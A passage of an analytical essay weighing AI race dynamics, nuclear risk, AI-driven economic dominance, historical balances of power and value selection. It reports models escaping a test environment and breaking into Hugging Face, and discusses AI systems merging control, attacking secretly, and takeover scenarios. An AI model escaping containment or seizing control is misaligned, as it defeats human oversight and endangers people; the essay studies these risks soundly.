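More teams usually mean more danger. If everyone's capability is public, the leader always wins, and it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. That level is just low enough that overtaking the leader isn't worth the risk. Adding teams tends to shrink *Δ*, so the leader chooses a lower safety level.

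The exception is a race decided mostly by skill in which each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take big risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model's most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities except the possible range. Real rivals, however, can imagine an opponent far stronger than the one they have. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust one another enough to agree on limits.

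### Models with other assumptions

Armstrong's model takes the number of teams as given. In *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2020), Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri instead assume that every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. They expect the number of teams to stay small, because only the most competitive ones take part. They also find that a lesser prize along the way makes it more likely that some team builds the dominant AI. AI companies have such a prize, since they can sell each model while they build the next.

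In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues assume that a disaster ruins only the careless team's own project, and that teams copy whichever strategy is doing better. If careless teams work 1.5 times as fast, and the final prize comes soon enough to matter more than income along the way, then everyone would do better with all teams being careful once the chance of ruin exceeds 33 percent. But teams tend to become careless until it exceeds 78 percent. Between these figures, regulation would help everyone. Below 33 percent, it would only slow useful work, and in some long races Han and colleagues find that encouraging more risk would make people better off.

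Whether a race needs regulation therefore depends heavily on who is harmed when a project goes wrong. A company that releases an unreliable chatbot loses customers and may learn from it, but one that releases an AI system nobody can control could kill its competitors' customers as well as its own. Han's model fits the first case better, and Armstrong's fits the second.

Both models leave out the permanent entrenchment that rivalry is supposed to prevent. In Armstrong's model, a successful AI is a good outcome whichever team builds it, except that the other teams are disappointed. If the winner might use its AI to rule everyone forever, having only one team would carry the least risk of an accident but perhaps the greatest risk of a dictatorship.

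### Small yearly risks over a long time

Small yearly risks of a ruinous war accumulate just as small yearly risks of lock-in do. A risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over a century, 0.5 percent to 39 percent, and 1 percent to 63 percent.

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has long studied nuclear risk, estimated the yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He counted three events in fifty years, or 6 percent a year, that could have set off a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and assumed that a third of such events would do so. He then gave such a crisis a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and gave that use a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year, or between 2 and 39 percent a century. In 2011 he settled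 on roughly 1 percent a year, because 10 percent seemed too high and 0.1 percent too low.

Forecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute were less pessimistic. The median nuclear expert gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predictions, gave 4 percent. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 0.1 and 0.05 percent a year. They are lower than Hellman's figure partly because they exclude nuclear wars that would kill less than a tenth of humanity.

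The near-misses of the Cold War suggest the risk of nuclear war was not negligible. During the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By one crewman's account, its exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to signal five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm.

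Nobody knows how close these incidents came to war. Petrov's superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. The absence of a nuclear war since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949 doesn't establish how large the risk was either. An annual risk of 0.5 percent would leave a 68 percent chance of 77 years without nuclear war, and a risk of 1 percent would leave a 46 percent chance. Only much higher risks look implausible, since 3 percent a year would leave just a 10 percent chance.

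Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. That would be the worst event in history, but about three billion would survive, and they might build better institutions or much worse ones. In the forecasting tournament, the nuclear experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would cause extinction by 2100 at about 0.5 percent.

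These numbers allow a crude comparison with entrenchment. Suppose that a singleton would have a 20 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and that such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The experts' figure for nuclear extinction is about 0.007 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of extinction under rivalry would reach 20 percent in roughly 3,000 years. If AI and engineered pathogens made the yearly risk ten times as high, it would take about 300 years. The 20 percent is an assumption, and the comparison leaves out the chance that a singleton would cause extinction by accident. Still, it suggests that rivalry may be the safer option for a few centuries but not indefinitely, unless the yearly risk keeps falling.

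### When one actor is enough

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to expect the risk to rise. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but we may eventually draw a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with metal, glass and an electric current.

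He argues that if technology keeps advancing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, or reliably solve global problems that require states to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that some would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it.

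Risk compounds across actors much as it does across years. If each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If a million people could build such a weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 63 percent. Few people would want to use one, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and then released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people.

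This argument is much stronger against a world of a million armed individuals than against one of five great powers. Each power could police its own inhabitants, and as long as all of them did, no world government would be necessary. But if a single power failed to do so, through incompetence or civil war, it could endanger the rest. The policing might also have to be very intrusive. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that constantly records them, and he recognizes that a despot could use such a system to become impossible to remove. If every country needed one, people everywhere could lose the freedom to resist any government, even if the world still had many governments.

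Some black balls would endanger the world through states instead. Bostrom considers a weapon that would let whichever side struck first safely destroy the other. Even if neither side wanted war, each would fear waiting, as in the security dilemma. Good policing at home would not help. The two sides would need a binding agreement or an authority above them both.

### If every government had its own obedient AI

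Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, applies similar reasoning to AI that does what its owners want. He expects the first AGI systems to follow human orders, because that seems easier than giving them good values and because the people in charge like power. The first group to own one could sabotage all the others, but its leaders might not dare, since that could start a nuclear war. In that case, more and more governments and groups would acquire AGI that can improve itself.

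Any of them could then order its AI to hide, improve itself in secret factories and attack when ready. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because the first attacker would probably win before anyone could retaliate. Even owners who want peace have to worry that a more vicious one will attack first. He thinks the world might survive if a few governments controlled a handful of such systems, "but not indefinitely". He notes that nuclear deterrence has lasted so far with only nine participants.

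His argument depends on attackers having a large advantage and being able to hide their preparations. If defenders could detect secret factories or retaliate after an attack, the game would not end after one move. Adding rivals also creates more potential attackers, but gives each attacker more opponents to defeat. Suppose that each of *N* owners has a 1 percent chance a year of attacking, and that an attacker has a 90 percent chance of defeating each of the others, independently. The expected number of successful takeovers a year is then 0.01 × *N* × 0.9ᴺ⁻¹. It rises from about 0.018 with two owners to 0.039 with ten, but falls to 0.003 with fifty. Meanwhile, the expected number of attacks rises from one every fifty years with two owners to one every two years with fifty, so a world with many owners might be ruined by failed attacks even if a single conqueror rarely won.

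Herd hopes the first governments to talk with a superhuman AI will see the danger, stop others from building more, and share the benefits. This would limit the number of rivals to a few, at least until someone works out how to give an AI good values and put it in charge. He would therefore address the dangers of a multipolar order by moving toward a singleton.

### Caution among AI companies in 2026

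In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI might soon automate AI research and outrun people's ability to control it. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to set the pace for everyone.

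That month OpenAI was also testing the hacking abilities of two models with their usual restrictions switched off. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) notes that OpenAI also suspended training on its next model, Astra, in August but had launched the model by September 11.

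Anthropic had argued that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion that was missing (Downes, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). But on November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Amodei called the delay substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. This resembles the race model with public information, in which the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

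The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The pause could still be useful if six weeks of work made the next model safer or its weights harder to steal. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had merely announced a gap it would have had anyway.

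Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Amodei proposed that the law require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days at first. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days and a 60-day wait by about 126. These delays are short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly behind. Amodei had written in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

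Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how hard AI is to make safe. If Lifland is right, no company or country could make AI safe enough just by using its lead to slow down.

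These events don't show how cautious a single developer would have been. It could have waited for years without fearing a competitor, but nobody would have embarrassed it into waiting.

### How rivals can make one another safer

Outsiders have a reason to reveal failures that those responsible would prefer to hide. In April 1986 workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. A world government might have kept it secret for longer. OpenAI itself disclosed its failure in the Hugging Face incident, but competitors' interest made it harder to forget. Amodei then argued publicly that it was more than one company's failure and that every leading developer should act as if it had happened to them, adding that milder incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

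Amodei (2026) also thinks companies can compete to be safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice, he writes, and customers and the media can have a similar effect. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the training delay was announced, so investors at least did not punish it. But a single day's price can have other causes, and the company had been public for less than two weeks.

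Amodei concedes that this strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. That is a bad trade if Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, as he believes.

Competition between companies contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and independent governments helped to stop further flights. Boeing developed the plane under pressure from Airbus's new A320neo, and it minimized changes that would have required more pilot training. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later, while the American regulator still said it was safe. The American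 regulator grounded it the next day. But the regulators had two crashes to learn from, and there might be no such opportunity after an AI disaster.

### Agreements between rivals

Rivals have also agreed to limit their arms races while they remained enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground in 1963, restricted missile defenses in 1972 and agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. But rivals sometimes cheat on these agreements or let them lapse. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret program to make them. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

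Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not what a data center is computing. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, with roughly the access employees have, so that others can check whether the companies are keeping their promises. Anthropic has begun to do this on its own. Amodei also welcomed an American step toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a much weaker measure than a limit on either country.

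Agreement looked closer among American companies. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down within a day of his making it in September, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed the idea two days earlier. But competitors that agree to hold back may break antitrust law, which is meant to keep them competing, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. The government can also act without the companies' consent. Parekh notes that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

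An agreement to slow a race can also protect whoever is in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed slowing down, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 had a similar effect among states. President Kennedy had warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and the treaty is one reason only nine have them today. But it recognized only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers, and required every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. Those five are also the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, where each can veto any binding resolution against itself.

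## Does a world of many powers tend to collapse into one?

Even if rival powers avoid destroying one another, one of them could conquer the others, outgrow them or persuade them to merge. Nobody would then have another power to turn to. Even a small yearly chance of this would make it likely over a long enough time, unless that chance fell quickly enough.

### A fixed chance and a shrinking one

A singleton may be an *absorbing state*, which a system can enter but not leave. A world of many powers is not an absorbing state, because it can always turn into a singleton later. If the chance of that is the same every year, the world will almost certainly end up with a singleton. Finnveden and colleagues make this argument about stable states in general.

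The argument fails if singletons break up often enough. If each year a world of many powers has a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing into one, and a singleton has a 1 percent chance of breaking up, then in the long run the world would be divided about 91 percent of the time. If the singleton's chance of breaking up were only 0.001 percent, the world would be divided about 1 percent of the time. The argument therefore works even if singletons aren't permanent, as long as they are much more durable than the division they replace.

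The argument also fails if the chance of collapse shrinks quickly. Suppose it is 10 percent in the first century, 5 percent in the second, 2.5 percent in the third, and so on. The chance that the world never collapses is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81 percent, because the risks for all the centuries add up to only 20 percent. A slower decline may not be enough. If the chance in century *n* is 10 percent divided by *n*, the sum of the risks grows without limit. The world then has a 47 percent chance of staying divided for a thousand centuries and a 24 percent chance for a million, and the chance keeps falling toward zero.

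Nobody knows which of these patterns is closest to the truth. Better defenses could shrink the risk, and a technology that turns small leads into large ones could increase it. In the halving example, three-quarters of the total risk falls in the first two centuries, so a defender of rivalry who hopes for that pattern should worry mostly about the near future.

### How a ruler can outrun the odds

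The same mathematics can work for a dictator. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will last another 20, then use those 20 to do the same for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If their chances of surviving these periods were 90, 95 and 97.5 percent, and the risk of losing power kept halving with each period, they too would have an 81 percent chance of ruling forever. Their yearly risk would fall from about 1 percent in the first period to 0.06 percent in the third.

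A regime could therefore pass the point of no return before anyone had invented the technology for permanent rule. Finnveden and colleagues add that it wouldn't have to commit all the resources needed for its stability at the start, or even decide which values to preserve. It could begin by making society stable and settle the rest over hundreds of years.

A ruler has one advantage over a world of many powers in such a process, which is that the ruler wants the regime to survive and can spend money on it. Each of several powers also wants to survive, but none has the same interest in the others' survival, and some may gain when a neighbor falls.

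### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could come to dominate the others without conquering them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could do this by growing until it produces nearly everything. At present, a larger economy doesn't increase its share of world output just by being larger. If two economies both grow at 3 percent a year, the larger one's share stays the same. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output and, in turn, more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to cause a large acceleration.

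He illustrates the idea with the curve

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. On this curve the growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that one economy has 60 percent of the world's output and grows at 6 percent a year, while the other has 40 percent and grows at 4 percent. After 15 years the larger economy has grown tenfold, from 60 to 600. The smaller has grown only from 40 to 100, so the split is about 86 to 14. A year and a half later the larger economy has grown a hundredfold, and the split is 98 to 2.

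These figures are sensitive to the starting point and to how strongly growth depends on size. From a 51/49 split, the larger economy would have only 58 percent of output after growing tenfold and 84 percent after growing a hundredfold. If growth rates rose only with the square root of an economy's size, the 60/40 split would become 75/25 after the larger economy grew tenfold and 91/9 after it grew a hundredfold. The leader pulls away in all these cases, but rivals have longer to respond in some. The curve reaches infinity in a finite time, so it can describe only a period before growth runs into physical limits.

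### Trade and self-sufficiency

Because countries trade, Davidson thinks the trading bloc is the unit that matters. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow without trading with others, the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to be sure of pulling ahead.

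Davidson considers it plausible that whichever country leads in AI could come to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. But Britain began with a very small share and never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output, so its rise is evidence that a leader's share can grow quickly, but not that it can pass half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

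But no country can make everything it needs. A country that stopped trading would have to recreate ASML's lithography machines before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third. He thinks a leading country might accept this, since its economy would recover in about 19 months if it doubled every year, or seven weeks if it doubled every month. A leading country could also separate gradually, or threaten a break to get favorable terms.

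This may be too optimistic about the leader's position. On the growth curve he uses, an economy cut to a third of its size would grow at a third of the rate, so the 19 months would become nearly three years. He also assumes everyone loses equally. If the Netherlands and Taiwan were among the excluded countries, the leader might lose more than they did.

### Whether followers can copy fast enough

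Davidson finds diffusion, the spread of technology from leaders to followers, a more convincing objection. Copying an invention is easier than making it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model helped others reproduce it, because it included a graph of how the model's performance improved when it used more computing power to answer.

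A leading country that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop its own companies from selling much of what they made, even though they would have strong reasons to sell it. AI could supply advice and designs anywhere, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. German workers might use American AI systems to build robots in German factories, and the robots that built the next generation would then already be in Germany.

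Earlier governments found it hard to keep an industrial lead at home. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until the 1840s. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, sailed to America anyway and helped set up a mill in Rhode Island from memory.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, disagreed with Davidson in comments on the essay. He argued that spying and copying happen at a human pace, so they wouldn't speed up just because the leader's AI systems were making progress a hundred times faster than normal. He also argued that secrets would leak less once AI systems had replaced the people who knew them, because there would be no equivalent of Slater. He thought that even a small country with a six-month lead might outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

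Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying as much as invention. Suppose a follower's output always matches the leader's from six months earlier. If output doubles every 24 years, the leader is about 1 percent ahead. If it doubles every year, the leader is 41 percent ahead, and if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as large. Copying can therefore keep the world multipolar during rapid growth only if the copying delay shrinks along with the doubling time.

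Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be enormous while AI software was improving very fast. Kokotajlo accepted that followers could nearly catch up if software progress then slowed and factories took many more years to grow. They still disagreed about how soon robots could reproduce quickly, and about whether companies such as ASML could demand a large share of the gains in return for their help.

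### What AI companies keep to themselves

Since Davidson's essay appeared in August 2025, more evidence has emerged about how fast AI research can speed up and how much of it stays secret. On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic. The main result was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before (AP, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, with most of the gain probably coming from AI's own contribution to the research. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

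This is an early form of the feedback in Davidson's argument, though it concerns software at one company and not a whole economy. Outsiders can easily miss it. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still believe in a single jump followed by the usual rate of progress. The company's internal models make that hard to believe. If open models trail the best public models by six months, and a company's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, open models are actually nine months behind.

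Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, and METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. A company can evidently withhold its research methods from the whole field. It would have to do so for commercial reasons even if it had no plan to outgrow the rest of the world.

But secrecy has limits. Researchers change employers, and a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up the revenue from selling it. Competitors also learn from the published result that a doubling of the pace is possible, much as they learned from the o1 graph that a new method worked. More than one company has unreleased models, so keeping secrets doesn't necessarily put a single developer far ahead.

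*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), gives another reason for doubt. A technical breakthrough takes time to turn into power, and rivals may need only enough power to resist. Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb wasn't built until 1945. The United States didn't gain control of the world with it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. But four years would be a very long delay if AI research were moving a hundred times faster.

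### A lead that space could make permanent

The last objection Davidson considers is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy and 51 of them form a bloc that outgrows the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25, and so on until two remain. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the original bloc. Davidson thinks a common ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

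He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. The most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in one country might also do it. He leaves out war, although rivals that saw they were falling behind might attack before it was too late.

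Even an overwhelming economic lead might be temporary. Once the leader had discovered nearly everything it could, its growth would slow and the others could catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the solar system while its lead lasted, and would keep that share after the others had matched its technology.

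Dividing space among countries in proportion to their output would preserve a lead without increasing it. A country with 60 percent of output could get nearly all of space only if arriving first gave it a large advantage, and Davidson doesn't try to settle whether it would. Other countries would have strong reason to stop it if they could.

### Whether one company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might gain by being the first to automate its own research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need factories and machines, since intelligence alone doesn't produce goods. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, far too much for any company to buy.

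The company could try to grow its own stock of machines. If it began with $1 trillion of machines that copied themselves and doubled in number every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months. Davidson expects a doubling time of about one year soon after AGI. At that rate, the same growth would take nine years, and competitors would probably have caught up by then. He later added that he found faster doubling more plausible, because the company might have AI far beyond the first AGI by the time it started building.

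Companies have an advantage over countries here because a company can refuse sales that would help its competitors, while a country contains many companies that want to make such sales. But the government would have to let it happen. Davidson considers the outcome unlikely but "strikingly plausible".

### How often balances have failed

Many countries have conquered all the states around them, though none has ever outgrown the rest of the world. *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), edited by Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and William Wohlforth, surveys more than forty systems of states, according to Oxford University Press (2019). In a related article of eight case studies covering over 2,000 years, the editors and their contributors found no general tendency toward a balance of power. Assyria came to dominate the ancient Middle East, Rome the Mediterranean, the Mauryan dynasty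 most of India, and Qin China.

*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), written after a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory cannot survive this evidence, though a weak version might. States sometimes unite against a threat, but that doesn't mean a balance will result.

However, none of these empires was permanent. Babylonians and Medes destroyed Assyria, and the Mauryan empire broke up after about 140 years. In several cases, peoples at the edge of a system helped bring down the power that dominated it. An empire that covered the whole Earth would have no such edge, at least until people lived independently in space. History therefore gives us reason to doubt that balances of power last, but little evidence about how long a world empire would last.

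### Why Qin succeeded and Europe's conquerors did not

*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. The two looked alike for a long time. In China, five would-be conquerors rose and fell over three centuries as other states allied against them or they overreached. Qin then succeeded, although it had been one of the weaker great powers.

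Hui attributes much of Qin's success to reforms that began in 356 BC. Qin introduced conscription, gave land to its male population and taxed the harvest heavily, replaced nobles with appointed officials, and extended its administration down to individual households. It started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers before the reforms and 51 of the 95 afterwards, and won 47 of those 51.

Other states formed alliances against only eight of Qin's wars, and Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances. The six other powers were busy fighting one another in 27 of the 95 wars. Qin also lied and paid bribes. It offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometer) to abandon an ally, then handed over six. After an alliance under a capable general defeated Qin in 247 BC, Qin bribed officials to spread a rumor that the general wanted the throne, and his king dismissed him. By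 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six powers could no longer match it even together. Qin conquered them one at a time between 230 and 221 BC.

European rulers with similar ambitions, including the French kings and the Habsburgs, weakened themselves by hiring mercenaries, borrowing on ruinous terms and selling public offices. They could win battles but seldom absorb the territory they conquered. Revolutionary France adopted conscription and direct rule, and by 1810 Napoleon had come close to repeating Qin's success. But his methods were new enough to alarm the rest of Europe, and most of the states he conquered lacked the kind of administration that Qin had taken over and used.

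Hui's account leaves more room for choice and luck than the explanation by Ko and colleagues, who emphasized the direction of nomadic attacks. It also suggests that well-organized states are easier to absorb than badly organized ones, because a conqueror can keep the officials and change whom they obey. A government run largely by AI might be even easier to take over, if a conqueror could replace the model.

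The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, fifteen years after it united China, but the empire returned under the Han, who inherited its administrative system. A unified state can therefore outlast the rulers who created it. This matters if the danger is a lasting loss of alternatives rather than one family's hold on power.

### When self-interest can preserve a balance

In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose modeled formally when selfish states would keep one another alive. In the basic version of their model, total strength is fixed, and any coalition with more than half of it can take whatever it wants from the others. A state is safe if some coalition needs it to reach a majority. Suppose four states have 35, 33, 30 and 2 percent of the world's strength. Any two of the three larger states have a majority, so no coalition needs the smallest, and the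 others can divide its strength among themselves.

The larger states can protect themselves by making concessions. If the first two threaten the third, the third can give 15 points to the first, raising the first to exactly 50 percent. The first state then can't defeat the other three together. The second won't help the first take more, since any gain would give the first a majority and leave the second unable to defend itself. Here, the fear of being next, which Davidson considers as an objection to outgrowing the world, preserves the system.

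The result depends on each state's strength staying fixed. If the state with 50 percent grows slightly faster than the others, it soon has a majority and no longer needs the others' consent. Davidson's curve describes such a world. The model also assumes that every state knows how strong the others are, but most of Qin's victims failed to recognize it as the main threat until it was too strong to stop.

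### Union by agreement

Powers might also choose to unite. Alexander Wendt argued in "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003) that increasingly destructive weapons and people's desire for recognition as equals would eventually produce a world state, perhaps within 200 years. "Inevitable" seems too strong given how little precedent there is. Scotland and England merged in 1707 and the American states formed a closer union in 1789, but an outside enemy or competitor usually encouraged such unions, and a world state would have none.

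AI could make union more attractive. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if AI greatly speeds up social change, human leaders might live through many wars and upheavals, and would want more stability just to keep their positions. Countries with conflicting aims could design an AI system to pursue a compromise, then give it the military power to enforce the agreement. Such a treaty could also leave them as separate states.

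AI systems might go further and merge. In 2019, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, discussed how two systems with different goals could jointly build a successor that gives some weight to each set of goals, then hand over everything they control. Human partners in a merger have to worry that the stronger one will later break its promises, but two AI systems could avoid this risk by both shutting down after building their successor.

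Suppose one AI system has a 60 percent chance of defeating another, and a war would destroy a quarter of their combined resources and leave the rest to the winner. On average, fighting would leave the stronger system with 45 percent of the original resources and the weaker one with 30 percent. Any merger that devotes between 45 and 70 percent of the total to the stronger system's goals is better for both than war, provided each values resources in proportion to their amount. But if each thought it had a 70 percent chance of winning, each would demand at least 52.5 percent, and no merger could satisfy both. Each would also have to check that the other had handed over everything and hadn't hidden a flaw in their joint successor.

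A merger like this could preserve a wider range of values than a conquest would, since the weaker side's goals would still count. But people under each system would lose the other as an alternative, and they might not have agreed to the merger. A union can let its members leave, as the European Union let Britain do in 2020. However, a member that could leave with its own army and AI could still threaten the others, so the powers most worried about war would be the least willing to allow members to leave.

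## Can unchecked competition fix values as firmly as a dictator would?

A world can keep many independent powers and still lose most of its variety. If people or AI systems with certain values grow even slightly faster than everyone else, those values can spread until almost nobody holds any others. This could lock in values globally even if nobody planned or wanted it. A dictator needs police to stop people from living differently, but under strong enough competition, anyone who lived differently would fall behind.

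### How selection works

Biologists describe this process with the replicator equation. If *x* is the share of agents that hold some value system, *f* is the rate at which their number grows, and *f̄* is the average growth rate of all agents, the share changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*).

A group gains share when it grows faster than average and loses share when it grows more slowly, even if its numbers are still rising.

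Suppose 1 percent of agents hold values that make them grow 1 percent faster per period than everyone else. Each period multiplies the ratio of this group to the others by 1.01. To reach 99 percent of all agents, the group has to raise that ratio from 1:99 to 99:1, or 9,801-fold, which takes about 920 periods. That is about nine centuries if a period is a year, but two and a half years if it is a day, as it could be for AI systems that copy themselves daily. With a 10 percent advantage, it would take only about 96 periods.

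Competition can fix values this firmly only if agents differ in their values, their successors inherit those values, one group keeps growing faster than the others, and nobody can stop the process. Small changes in these conditions can matter a lot. If 0.2 percent of the faster-growing group's successors switched to the other values each period, the group would level off at about 80 percent of the population. If 1 percent switched, it would die out. A group's advantage may also fade as the group becomes common, in which case several value systems can coexist.

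### What competition might wear away

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) applied this reasoning to colonists spreading from star to star. He assumed that they have varied values, that each colony can act on its own, and that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, so whoever arrives first gets them. Eventually, the colonists at the frontier would be those whose ancestors had moved fastest.

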